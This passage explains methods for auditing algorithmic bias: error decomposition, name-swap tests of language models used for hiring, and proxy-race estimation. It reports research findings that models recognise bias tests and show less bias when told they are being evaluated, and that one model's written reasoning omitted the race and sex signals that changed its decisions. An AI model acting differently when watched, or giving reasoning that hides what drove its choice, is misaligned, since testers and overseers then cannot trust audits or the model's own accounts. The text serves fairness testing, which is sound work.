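If the outcome is reliable, the tester can look for causes in the model and its data. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's error rate into three parts:

- **Noise** is the error that would remain with the best possible predictions from the available features.
- **Bias**, in a narrow statistical sense, is the error that arises because the type of model can't fit the group's pattern.
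- **Variance** is the error that arises because the model depends on which people happened to be in the training data. It is usually larger when a group has few examples.

The gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in each part:

$$\text{gap} = (N_1 - N_2) + (B_1 - B_2) + (V_1 - V_2)$$

Suppose one group's error rate of 20% consists of 10 points of noise, 4 of bias and 6 of variance, and the other group's 12% consists of 8, 2 and 2. The eight-point gap then consists of two points of noise, two of bias and four of variance. More training examples could remove the part due to variance, and a more flexible model could remove the part due to bias. Removing the part due to noise would require new features that distinguish people who have the same values for the current ones. Without new features, the error rates can match only if the model makes worse predictions than it could for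 at least one group.

Testers can estimate variance by retraining the model on different samples. They can also train it on increasingly large samples and plot each group's error rate. These curves usually flatten toward the level of error that more data can't remove.

Noise is much harder to estimate, and no method is reliable without assumptions about the data. In a dataset of US incomes, one method estimated the noise at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women. Another estimated it at no more than 4% for men and 3% for women. Both methods found more noise for men, but their estimates for men contradict each other.

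Chen and colleagues trained models on three datasets:

- **Income.** The model missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates by 40%, but the curves suggested that about four points would remain with unlimited data. Among managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and only 16% of such men, so more detailed job categories might help.
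- **Deaths in intensive care.** White patients made up 71% of the data but did not have the lowest error rate. Hispanic patients, who made up 3%, did. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates but had very different error rates. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups.
- **Book ratings.** Predictions were less accurate for books by women. The curves suggested that more reviews of women's books could close the gap completely.

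The intensive-care result shows that a small group doesn't always get the worst predictions. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026) found the same in a model that screens eye photographs for damage from diabetes. Patients of Indian origin were one of the smallest groups, and the model worked best for them.

### Harder cases or a different pattern?

A group can also have a higher error rate because more of its members are hard to predict. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will be readmitted:

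| | Group A patients | Group A error rate | Group B patients | Group B error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One illness | 800 | 5% | 400 | 5% |
| Several illnesses | 200 | 25% | 600 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 9% | 1,000 | 26% |

The overall gap is 17 points. To find how much comes from the mix of cases, the tester can apply group A's error rates to group B's patients, which gives 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 25% = 17%. The mix explains eight points (17 − 9). The remaining nine (26 − 17) arise because the model makes more errors for group B among patients with several illnesses. Perhaps the same illnesses lead to readmission more often in group B because its members get less care at home.

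The answer changes if the tester instead applies group B's error rates to group A's patients, which gives 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40%, or 12%. The mix then explains 14 points and the different pattern only three. Both calculations are valid. Their results differ mainly because one applies group A's error rate to the extra complex cases and the other applies group B's. A tester can report both results or their average, which is 11 points for the mix and six for the pattern.

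The share of the gap attributed to the mix of patients also depends on how finely they are categorized. If patients in the "several illnesses" category average five illnesses in group B and two in group A, splitting that category by number of illnesses would increase that share.

Real data has too many features for such a table, so Pfohl and colleagues weight the whole population to resemble one group. They compare the model's performance on the weighted population with that on the group. If the two match, the difference in features can account for the gap. In US census data, the difference in features explained much of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups when a model predicted income, but generally not when a model predicted who had public health insurance. Knowing people's race or ethnicity improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group, which suggests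 that the same features were related to coverage differently in different groups.

### Which features are responsible?

An operator who knows that the mix of cases causes a gap still needs to know which features to investigate. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), Feng, Singh and colleagues first split a gap into a part from the mix and a part from the pattern, then divide each part among individual features. Because a feature's contribution can depend on the order in which features are added, they use Shapley values, which average the contribution over all possible orders.

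The researchers tested their method on simulated data in which they knew the cause. In one simulation, they changed only one feature, which in turn affected a second. Their method correctly ranked the first as more important, while three other methods ranked the second higher. In another simulation, they used each method's top-ranked features to revise a model, and the revisions based on their method worked best.

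They also applied it to two real gaps. Both were between populations other than protected groups, but the calculation would be the same:

- **Hospital readmissions.** A model's accuracy fell from 70% for patients in general to 53% for heart failure patients, mainly because of the mix of cases. Nearly every feature differed between the two populations, but two diagnoses related to drugs and mental health contributed most. The hospital's doctors found this plausible, because over 80% of its heart failure patients had reported using drugs or other substances.
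- **Public health insurance.** A model trained in Nebraska was 84% accurate there and 66% accurate in Louisiana, mainly because the pattern differed. Income contributed most, perhaps because the cost of living differs between the states.

Several other methods address narrower questions. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) gives a formula for how a gap changes when a model moves to a new hospital. If accuracy is four points higher for group A at the old hospital, and the move lowers accuracy by two points for group A and eight for group B, the new gap is 4 + 8 − 2, or ten points. The formula shows which group lost more accuracy but not why. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests whether any subgroup's performance has fallen by more than a set tolerance, with separate tests for changes in the mix and in the pattern. *Causal Explanations for Disparate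 Trends* (2025) searches for subgroups in which one cause strongly explains a gap, since a single cause rarely explains it for everyone. The user has to supply a diagram of what causes what, and a wrong diagram can produce a wrong explanation.

Developers often use heat maps to see which parts of an image influenced a model. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* compared average heat maps for the ethnic groups in the eye-screening data. The maps were very similar, even for groups on which the model did worse, and their similarity had no significant link to performance. The heat maps therefore didn't explain the gaps in performance, although averaging could have hidden individual failures.

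*Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, by Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues, starts with a known cause of error, training data that overstates how often the outcome occurs in one subgroup, and calculates when a bias scan of the model's predictions would detect it. For example, if the subgroup's true risk is 30% and the training data doubles the odds, the model predicts 46%. If the test data contains 100 different combinations of attributes, the paper's formulas imply that the scan needs about 530 people from the subgroup to detect this distortion. When the researchers added such distortions to the COMPAS data, the results agreed well with the theory.

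The calculation assumes that the test data is free of the distortion. If the test outcomes overstated the risk in the same way, the predictions would match them and the scan would find nothing.

### One threshold, unequal error rates

A gap in error rates can also appear when the predictions are as good as possible and the same threshold applies to everyone. Suppose a lender knows each applicant's exact risk of default and refuses anyone above 20%:

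| Risk of default | Group A applicants | Group B applicants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 200 | Approve |
| 10% | 200 | 200 | Approve |
| 15% | 100 | 200 | Approve |
| 40% | 200 | 400 | Refuse |

The lender refuses 14% of the group A applicants who would have repaid (120 of 860) and 31% of those in group B (240 of 780). The rates differ only because more of group B's applicants are high-risk. This is the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. Pfohl and colleagues point out that even unlimited, representative data would not remove it. The gap may still be unjust if group B's higher risk results from past discrimination, but a better model would close it only if new features separated people who now share a 40% risk.

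Some testers therefore ask whether the lender applied different standards to the two groups. An outcome test checks this by comparing how often approved borrowers in each group default. If the lender demanded more of group B, group B's approved borrowers should default less often than group A's.

In this example, the test gives the wrong answer. Among approved borrowers, 7.5% of group A (60 of 800) and 10% of group B (60 of 600) default. By this test, the lender appears to favour group B, although it applies the same threshold to both groups. Now suppose the lender becomes stricter with group B only, and refuses group B applicants who have a 15% risk of default. Group B's default rate falls to 7.5% (30 of 400), so the test finds no difference between the groups, even though the lender now discriminates against group B.

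The test fails because an average includes many people who were far from the threshold. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. A better comparison uses only the riskiest borrowers the lender approved. If both groups face the same threshold, 15% of these borrowers default in each group. If the rule is stricter for group B, the rates are 15% in group A and 10% in group B, which reveals the double standard. Obermeyer and colleagues applied the same principle when they swapped patients until those at the margin were equally ill.

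A tester can make this comparison for an algorithm if its scores are available and enough people are near the threshold. A human decision-maker leaves no score, so the tester has to infer the threshold. A threshold test does this with a statistical model that estimates each group's distribution of risk and the threshold applied to that group. The estimates must reproduce both the approval rate and the default rate. In the example, group B's rates are 60% and 10% under the common threshold, and 40% and 7.5% under the stricter one. The result depends on the assumed shape of the risk distribution, because different shapes can reproduce the same two rates with different thresholds.

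Both tests also rely on the recorded outcome. If a lender reports late payments more readily for one group, that group will seem to have received more lenient treatment.

### Causes that observational data cannot separate

Some explanations fit the same records equally well, so a tester needs other evidence to choose between them.

A higher recorded rate of the outcome in one group may be real or may come from how people record it, as with the arrests in the COMPAS dispute. Ravishankar and colleagues give the example of marijuana in the United States, where police arrested Black people for possession at much higher rates even though Black and white people used it at similar rates. Showing this required evidence about use that was separate from the arrest records.

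An error gap caused by a poor model can look like the result of a difference between groups. Suppose a model predicts that nobody will be readmitted, and patients with several illnesses are readmitted more often. The model will err more often for whichever group has a larger share of such patients, and the weighting method will attribute the gap to the mix of cases. That attribution is arithmetically correct, but a better model might have removed most of the gap. Training a better model can prove that the old one was at fault, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

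Noise may come from a feature nobody recorded, mistakes in recording the outcome, or events nobody could have predicted. To tell these apart, an operator would have to collect new features or check a sample of outcomes by hand. Feng and colleagues note that a pattern that differs between groups can also have several causes, including a real difference between the populations, different ways of measuring or defining the outcome, or a missing feature.

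If two groups have almost no similar cases, a tester can't separate the mix from the pattern. If every group A patient were under 40 and every group B patient over 60, the records wouldn't show how the model performs on older members of group A. Any division of the gap would then rest on assumptions about patients who aren't in the data.

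## What can outsiders learn by changing the inputs?

Explaining a gap usually takes records that only the operator has, but applicants, journalists and academics can often submit cases of their own. In a paired test, the tester submits two cases that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the applicant's name, and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ in the same direction across many pairs, the signal caused the difference, because nothing else changed.

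In a paired test, the tester assigns each invented applicant's group, so they don't have to guess a protected attribute. But an invented applicant never does the job, so the test can't measure error rates or show which of two different outputs was right.

### From job applications to software

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Balakrishnan, 2022) traces the method to activist research in the 1940s and 1950s, when communities organised their own tests to publicise discrimination. Researchers later switched to correspondence experiments, which use written applications from invented people. In the best-known one, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than applicants with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026)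 puts that gap at about 3.2 percentage points. A later experiment with 83,000 applications found a gap of 1.6 points within the same employer.

An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so field experimenters have to vary the résumés and compare averages. With software, a tester can submit the same résumé under both names in separate requests and compare the two answers directly. Testing tens of thousands of pairs this way is practical.

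### Designing the test

A tester can change the names on job applications to check whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, responds to race when it screens applicants. The names must signal race clearly, and the tester should use many of them, because a handful might share some other association. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, sampled 100,000 names from North Carolina's voter records. They trained a statistical model to predict race and sex from a name, then kept the 20 most distinctive full names for each group.

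They also asked the language models to state each invented applicant's race and sex. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Without this check, a tester who finds no effect can't tell whether the model ignored race or failed to detect it.

When a test changes the name on an application, the rest of the application has to fit either name. Gaebler and colleagues started with real applications from 801 people seeking teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They removed references to husbands, wives and ethnic background, and changed titles and pronouns to match the new name. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three large, diverse Texas universities, chosen at random.

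Wording can affect the result, so the tester should ask in several ways. Gaebler and colleagues made four new versions of their instructions by having a model translate them into a foreign language and back, and the gaps changed only modestly. Other tests are more sensitive to wording. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), which measures how models allocate charitable aid, compared people whose need had outside causes with people who had caused it themselves. Asking who was "most deserving of support" raised the median gap between the two groups from $165 to $381.

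The tester should also repeat requests, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Even a consistent model may react to a new name for reasons unrelated to race. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) therefore swaps one White woman's name for another's as a baseline.

*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) shows how often a name change can alter a ranking. The experiment gave every candidate in a pool the same name, then replaced it with another name for all of them at once. The top-ranked candidate changed in 17% of pools of ten and 45.5% of pools of 50, although no candidate's name gave them an advantage over the others. Changed outputs are therefore evidence of bias only if the changes favour one group more often than the other.

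### A small example

Suppose a model answers yes or no to 1,000 résumés, each submitted once with a White name and once with a Black name:

| | Black name: yes | Black name: no |
|---|---|---|
| **White name: yes** | 540 | 40 |
| **White name: no** | 20 | 400 |

The selection rates are 58% and 56%. In 940 pairs the name made no difference, so the evidence comes from the other 60. If race had no effect, these should split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues use, checks whether the split of 40 to 20 is too uneven for chance:

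$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|40-20|-1)^2}{60} \approx 6.0$$

Here *b* and *c* are the numbers of pairs that favoured each group. The p-value is about 0.014. A tester who treated the two sets of résumés as unrelated samples would get a p-value of 0.37 and miss the gap. Pairing helps because it removes the variation between strong and weak résumés.

The impact ratio is 56/58, or 0.97, so this model would easily pass the four-fifths rule. A paired test can detect an effect far too small for that rule to flag.

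The test assumes the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues had four pairs from each job posting, so they also calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole postings.

### Two audits from 2024

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which measure how similar a résumé is to a job description. The researchers put different names on more than 500 résumés and selected the 10% most similar to each description. White names were significantly over-represented in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. When Black men competed with White men, White men had the advantage in every test. (These percentages count the tests that found a significant difference, and don't show how large it was.)

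The advantage shifted from White to Black names when the researchers chose different White names. In the main test, the White names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in a large collection of text, to reflect the US population. When the names were equally common, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The main test may better predict who would lose out in practice, if real Black applicants tend to have rarer names. The second test suggests that the models were reacting largely to how common a name was.

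Gaebler and colleagues got a different result when they had eight chat models read each application and rate the applicant from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. The results probably differ partly because developers train chat models further to give answers people find desirable. Gaebler and colleagues suggest that this training prevents overt discrimination but may leave biases that are hard to predict.

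### What tests of newer models find

Gao and colleagues gave 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, the same 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real job postings. Four of the models show the range of results:

| Model | Callback gap by race | Callback gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 points for White names | 1.92 points for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Within chance | 5.80 points for women |
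| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points for Black names | 2.12 points for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Within chance | Within chance |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured the White name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443. No later model significantly favoured White names or men. The largest gap by race was 3.01 points in favour of Black names, in a small Llama model from 2024. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training reversed the bias. That is plausible, but GPT-3.5-turbo alone is weak evidence about all models of its generation.

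Gaps can be larger when the prompt resembles real hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias when simple prompts told the models not to discriminate. They then added details of a company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female applicants. Removing the diversity language from one company's description made little difference.

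The models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the race or sex signal changed. The model never mentioned race or sex in its written reasoning.

The most recent models in these audits did better, at least with simple prompts. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency medicine. None of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It also found no sign of the reversal reported in FairFund-Bench, where models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side.

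Their result is more informative than simply finding no difference, because they also calculated how large a gap they could have missed. In hiring, they could rule out an average penalty for Black candidates of more than about 0.05 places in a ranking of four. In lending and medicine, they could rule out only average penalties larger than 0.13 and 0.23 places, respectively. Black names received ratings about 0.05 points higher than White names on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after the correction.

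The order of the list mattered at least as much as race. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average, so a tester who always put the White candidate first could have mistaken this advantage for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. In one check, Black applicants seemed to do much worse with reworded instructions, but the researchers then noticed that the two groups had received different applications. The difference disappeared on applications that both groups shared.

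### Why the results disagree

Some tests change more than group membership. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 1% to 3%. But the versions also described applicants differently, with words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones.

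Keita and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 300 résumés with identical descriptions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of the four when told to act as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the original gap, and the descriptions explained the rest.

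The bias a test finds also depends on the task. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova and Eremenko, 2025) found negligible differences when models answered exam questions in the role of different people, but pronounced ones when the models gave advice on salary negotiations. A model might invite women to interview slightly more often than men and still suggest lower pay for them.

The findings of Karvonen and Marks are therefore compatible with those of Vohra and Ravikiran. The newer models may be less biased, or they may only look that way because the prompts were minimal and the résumés came from 12 invented profiles. Testing the newer models with the company descriptions would help distinguish between these explanations.

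### Chatbots that know the user's name

People also use chatbots to write their own résumés, get advice or make up stories, and some chatbots remember the user's name. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took real ChatGPT prompts and generated new responses as if the user had a different name. They used only the first message of each chat, because a different response might have changed what the user wrote next.

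A second language model compared the responses and judged whether they reinforced a harmful stereotype, for example by suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John. The same prompt can produce either suggestion by chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reverse stereotypes. If 3% of pairs fitted the stereotype and 2.5% reversed it, the net rate would be 0.5%.

Across random English prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%, and response quality did not differ significantly between men's and women's names. As with the pooled hiring figures, the average hid differences between tasks. The rate was above 2% for GPT-3.5-turbo when users asked for a story, but below 1% for the other models on every task. Stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common in the models before their final stage of training.

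The results for race are less certain, because human raters agreed less with the second model about racial stereotypes than about gender ones. The test also uses the same prompts for every name, so it misses any bias that arises because groups write differently or ask about different things.

Outsiders can't repeat the study on private chats, but they can apply its method to public collections of prompts. Results for different chatbots are comparable only if the prompts, names and grading model stay the same.

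### Who sees a job advertisement?

Advertisers choose a target audience, but the platform's algorithm decides which of those people see the advertisement. An outside tester can buy advertisements and observe who receives them.

One advertisement isn't enough to test the algorithm, because its audience also depends on who is online and what other advertisers are bidding. Suppose a tester places two advertisements for delivery drivers at the same time, with the same budget, target audience and required qualifications. The first is for a company that employs mostly men, and the second is for one that employs mostly women. If men make up 60% of the people who see the first advertisement and 45% of those who see the second, neither the time of day nor the qualifications can explain the difference. The algorithm has probably used each advertisement's content to predict who would respond.

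*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) was the first study to account for qualifications in this kind of test. It found that Facebook's delivery of job ads was skewed by gender beyond what differences in qualifications could justify, but found no such skew on LinkedIn. The method used only tools available to any advertiser, so it didn't need the platforms' cooperation. It can show that delivery is skewed but not which part of the algorithm is responsible. Both platforms may have changed since 2021.

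### A name signals more than race

Keita and colleagues note that names also suggest education, income and citizenship, and Eloundou and colleagues add religion and age. If a model marks down names that suggest a poor background, and the Black names in a test suggest such a background more often than the White names do, the test will show a racial gap. The applicants are worse off either way, but the developer needs to know which association to correct. A tester can investigate by adding White names that suggest a similar background or age.

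A test for racial bias can give different results depending on how the tester signals race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million prompts asking for health, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race with a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals produced clear gaps between racial groups in opposite directions. A tester who used only one signal would have found a different direction from most signals about a third of the time.

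Names usually produced little difference between Black and White users, perhaps because the models often did not infer race from them. GPT-5.2 identified the user as Black for 9% to 36% of the Black names, depending on the list, but for 99% of the explicit labels. Gaebler and colleagues reported much higher figures for names, but they used full names in complete applications, whereas Tonneau and colleagues gave only a first name and let the model answer "unknown". Dialect had a stronger effect than names, but it also changes the vocabulary and grammar of the request, so the effect may not be due to race alone.

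### No effect in the pairs, a gap between the groups

A system can pass every name-swap test and still select one group much less often. Suppose a screening program rejects applicants who have had a break in employment and accepts the rest. It never reads names, so swapping them wouldn't change its decisions. If 80% of male applicants and 60% of female applicants have had no break, the impact ratio is 0.75.

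Removing names doesn't solve this problem. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signals from the real teaching applications, the impact ratios changed little, and a statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from the remaining text. Karvonen and Marks found that language models favoured applicants who belonged to an alumni group of a historically Black college, even though the résumés had no names.

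A tester can vary colleges and employment breaks as well as names. But colleges and employment breaks may be relevant to the job, so the tester has to decide whether a difference in treatment is justified. A tester needs data on real applicants to find out how often the system selects each group in practice.

### Models that recognise a test

Résumés that differ only in the name look like a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four identical applications with names from different racial groups, the models always ranked them as tied. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a racial preference. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time.

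The researchers then disguised the test by giving the four candidates different qualifications and balancing these across races over many lists. Only 2% of responses to this version identified it as a fairness test unprompted. With a multiple-choice question the figure was 70%, but it was 74% for lists with no racial contrast, so the question itself seems to have suggested the answer. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, likewise found that a question that measures recognition well in one model can do little better than chance in another.

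Models may show less bias when they know they are being tested. In *Value Leakage* (2026), an experiment on how models' own values influence their answers, telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias. Gaps by race or sex might shrink in the same way, so a test that is easy to recognise may underestimate them. Testers can make a test harder to recognise by sending one application per request and including realistic job details.

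Even a well-disguised test covers only the system the tester can reach. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the hiring software company Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. Gao and colleagues tested general-purpose models, so their results can't show how Workday's product treats applicants. An outsider could test such a product by submitting paired applications through employers' websites, as in the original field experiments. This would test the whole process, but with far fewer pairs, and the tester often couldn't tell whether the software or a person had rejected an applicant.

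## How is a gap estimated when group membership is not recorded?

Unlike a paired test, a test on real applicants requires a record of each person's group, which often does not exist. US mortgage lenders must report applicants' race, but the law generally bars lenders from asking about it for car loans and other kinds of credit. The same law prohibits racial discrimination in lending, and to check these loans for it, a tester has to estimate each borrower's race from a proxy, a recorded variable such as a surname or address.

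Large sums can depend on these estimates. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, and the Justice Department took action against the car lender Ally over discriminatory loan prices. The case cost Ally $98 million, including $80 million for borrowers. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) describes how a method based on surnames and addresses supported the case.

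The tester uses each person's name and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each race, then combines those probabilities with the outcomes to estimate the gap. Even if the probabilities are right, the second step can produce an estimate that is far too small or too large.

### From a name and an address to a probability

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) uses two census tables, one with the racial mix of people with each surname and one with the racial mix of each small area. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, calculate the probability that someone belongs to race *r* as

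$$\frac{s_r \times g_r}{\sum_k s_k \times g_k}$$

Here *s*ᵣ is the share of people with that surname who belong to race *r*, and *g*ᵣ is the share of all people of race *r* who live in that area. The denominator adds up the same product for every race, so the probabilities total 1. The factor *g*ᵣ is proportional to the race's share of the area divided by its share of the country, so an address changes the probabilities only if the area's racial mix differs from the national one.

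One census tract in Autauga County, Alabama, was 86% White, 10% Black, 2% Hispanic and 1% Asian or Pacific Islander in 2010. Suppose a resident has a surname whose bearers are 55% Black and 40% White, and take round figures for the national shares:

| Group | Share of surname | Share of tract | National share | Surname × tract ÷ national | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40% | 86% | 64% | 0.538 | 53.6% |
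| Black | 55% | 10% | 12% | 0.458 | 45.7% |
| Hispanic | 4% | 2% | 16% | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| Asian | 1% | 1% | 5% | 0.002 | 0.2% |

From the surname alone, this person is more likely to be Black. The address makes White slightly more likely.

Multiplying the two sources is valid only if surname and place are independent within each race. For example, a White person called Smith must be as likely as any other White person to live in a given place. But relatives who share a surname often live near each other. The census race categories are also broad enough to combine groups with different surnames who tend to live in different places. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that an Asian American called Gupta is more likely than others in that category to live in the eastern United States.

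The census tables must also accurately represent the people in the test. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) reports that the census undercounts minority groups and that its surname table leaves out many minority surnames because it includes only names with at least 100 bearers. Customers may also differ from residents. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) reports that Hispanic people made up 45% of residents in the Los Angeles area but only 17% of the mortgage applicants studied there.

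A newer version, BIFSG, adds first names. It multiplies each term in the formula by the share of people of that race who have the first name. If three in 1,000 Black people and one in 1,000 people in every other group share the Alabama resident's first name, the probability that the resident is Black rises from 46% to 72%. BIFSG also assumes that, within each race, first names are unrelated to surnames and places.

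Xin and colleagues applied BIFSG to 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race, and assigned each voter to the most likely group. Their figures imply that 81% of the labels were right, but the method labelled almost a third of Black voters (140,072 of 433,825) as White.

### Assigning people or weighting them

Testers commonly combine the probabilities with outcomes in one of two ways. The first is to assign each person to their most likely group and compare the groups as if these assignments were correct. Some testers assign only people whose probability of belonging to that group exceeds a threshold, such as 80%, and drop the rest. The second way is to count each person partly in each group, so someone with an 80% probability of belonging to group A counts as 0.8 of a person in A and 0.2 in B.

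Suppose a lender receives applications from two areas of 1,000 people each. Group A makes up 80% of the first area and 20% of the second, and the tester knows only where each applicant lives. If the lender approves 50% of group A and 70% of group B in both areas, the true gap in approval rates is 20 percentage points.

The first area then has 540 approvals (400 from A and 140 from B) and the second has 660. Assignment counts everyone in the first area as A and everyone in the second as B, so the estimated approval rates are 54% for A and 66% for B, a gap of 12 points. Weighting counts 80% of the first area's approvals and 20% of the second's as A's, which gives A 564 approvals among 1,000 people. The estimated rates are then 56.4% for A and 63.6% for B, a gap of 7.2 points.

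Now suppose the lender ignores group membership and approves 50% of applicants in the first area and 70% in the second. The true rates are 54% for A and 66% for B, because most of A lives in the area with fewer approvals. Weighting gets this right, but assignment overstates the gap:

| | Approval depends on group | Approval depends on area |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 20 points | 12 points |
| Weighting | 7.2 points | 12 points |
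| Assignment | 12 points | 20 points |

The race probabilities are correct in both cases, so better predictions from the same addresses would not help.

### Why the estimates are wrong

Weighting divides each area's approvals between the groups in proportion to their size, so it gives the wrong gap when approval depends on group. It assigns group A 432 approvals in the first area instead of 400, and 132 in the second instead of 100. Those 64 extra approvals, divided by A's 1,000 members, raise A's estimated approval rate by 6.4 points. Group B's estimated rate falls by the same amount, so the estimated gap is 12.8 points too small.

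Chen and colleagues proved the general rule. If the probabilities are right, the weighted rate and the true rate have the same denominator, the size of the group. They differ only in how many approvals they credit to the group. Among people with the same proxy value *z*, weighting multiplies the group's share by the approval rate, while the true calculation counts members who were approved. The difference between these is the covariance, which measures how strongly membership and approval go together. In a large sample, the error for group *u* is therefore

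$$\text{weighted rate} - \text{true rate} = -\frac{E\big[\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbb{1}[\text{group}=u],\ \text{outcome} \mid z)\big]}{P(\text{group}=u)}$$

where *E* is the average over everyone's proxy values. In each area of the example, the covariance for A is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.7), or −0.032. Dividing by A's half of the population and reversing the sign gives the same 6.4 points.

Weighting gives the correct gap if outcome and group are unrelated among people with the same proxy value. It understates the gap if the disadvantaged group does worse than others with the same proxy value, and overstates it if the group does better. In one of the paper's examples, a lender approves 70% of the advantaged group and 80% of the disadvantaged group in a high-income area, and 20% and 30% in a low-income area. The advantaged group makes up 70% of the high-income area and 30% of the low-income area.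 The true gap is 10 points in favour of the advantaged group, because more of its members live in the high-income area. Weighting gives an estimate of 18.4 points, and assignment gives 46.

An algorithm's decisions satisfy the condition exactly if the proxy includes every input the algorithm uses, because people with the same proxy value then all get the same decision, whatever their group. But census tables don't give the probability of each race for every combination of income, debt and credit history, so the tester would need another source for those probabilities.

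Errors from assignment are harder to predict because they depend on differences both within and between areas. When approval depends only on area, members of A who live in the second area are approved more often than most of A. Assignment counts them as B, which lowers A's estimated approval rate. Differences within an area can instead raise A's estimated rate, as they do when approval depends only on group.

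Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which they knew the applicants' race. They used only the census tract as a proxy. Assignment overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. The formula predicts that weighting would understate the gaps here, because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved White applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

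Raising the assignment threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63% and generally increased the overestimate of the gap. The error was smaller at 50% because opposing errors happened to offset each other, so 50% isn't a safe choice. For Asian applicants, assignment could overestimate or underestimate the gap.

### Proxy race in a regression

Average prices may differ between groups because one group is younger or buys more insurance. Auditors therefore often use a regression to estimate the average price difference between groups after allowing for other variables. Xin and colleagues examined what happens when the group labels in such a regression come from BIFSG.

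They gave each of the North Carolina voters the average car insurance price for someone of that age and sex in the same ZIP code. The prices were for a standard driver with good credit, a clean record and a 2017 Honda Accord. These are the differences from White drivers in dollars a month, before any adjustment:

| Group | Self-reported race | Mixing of groups alone | Proxy race |
|---|---|---|---|
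| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

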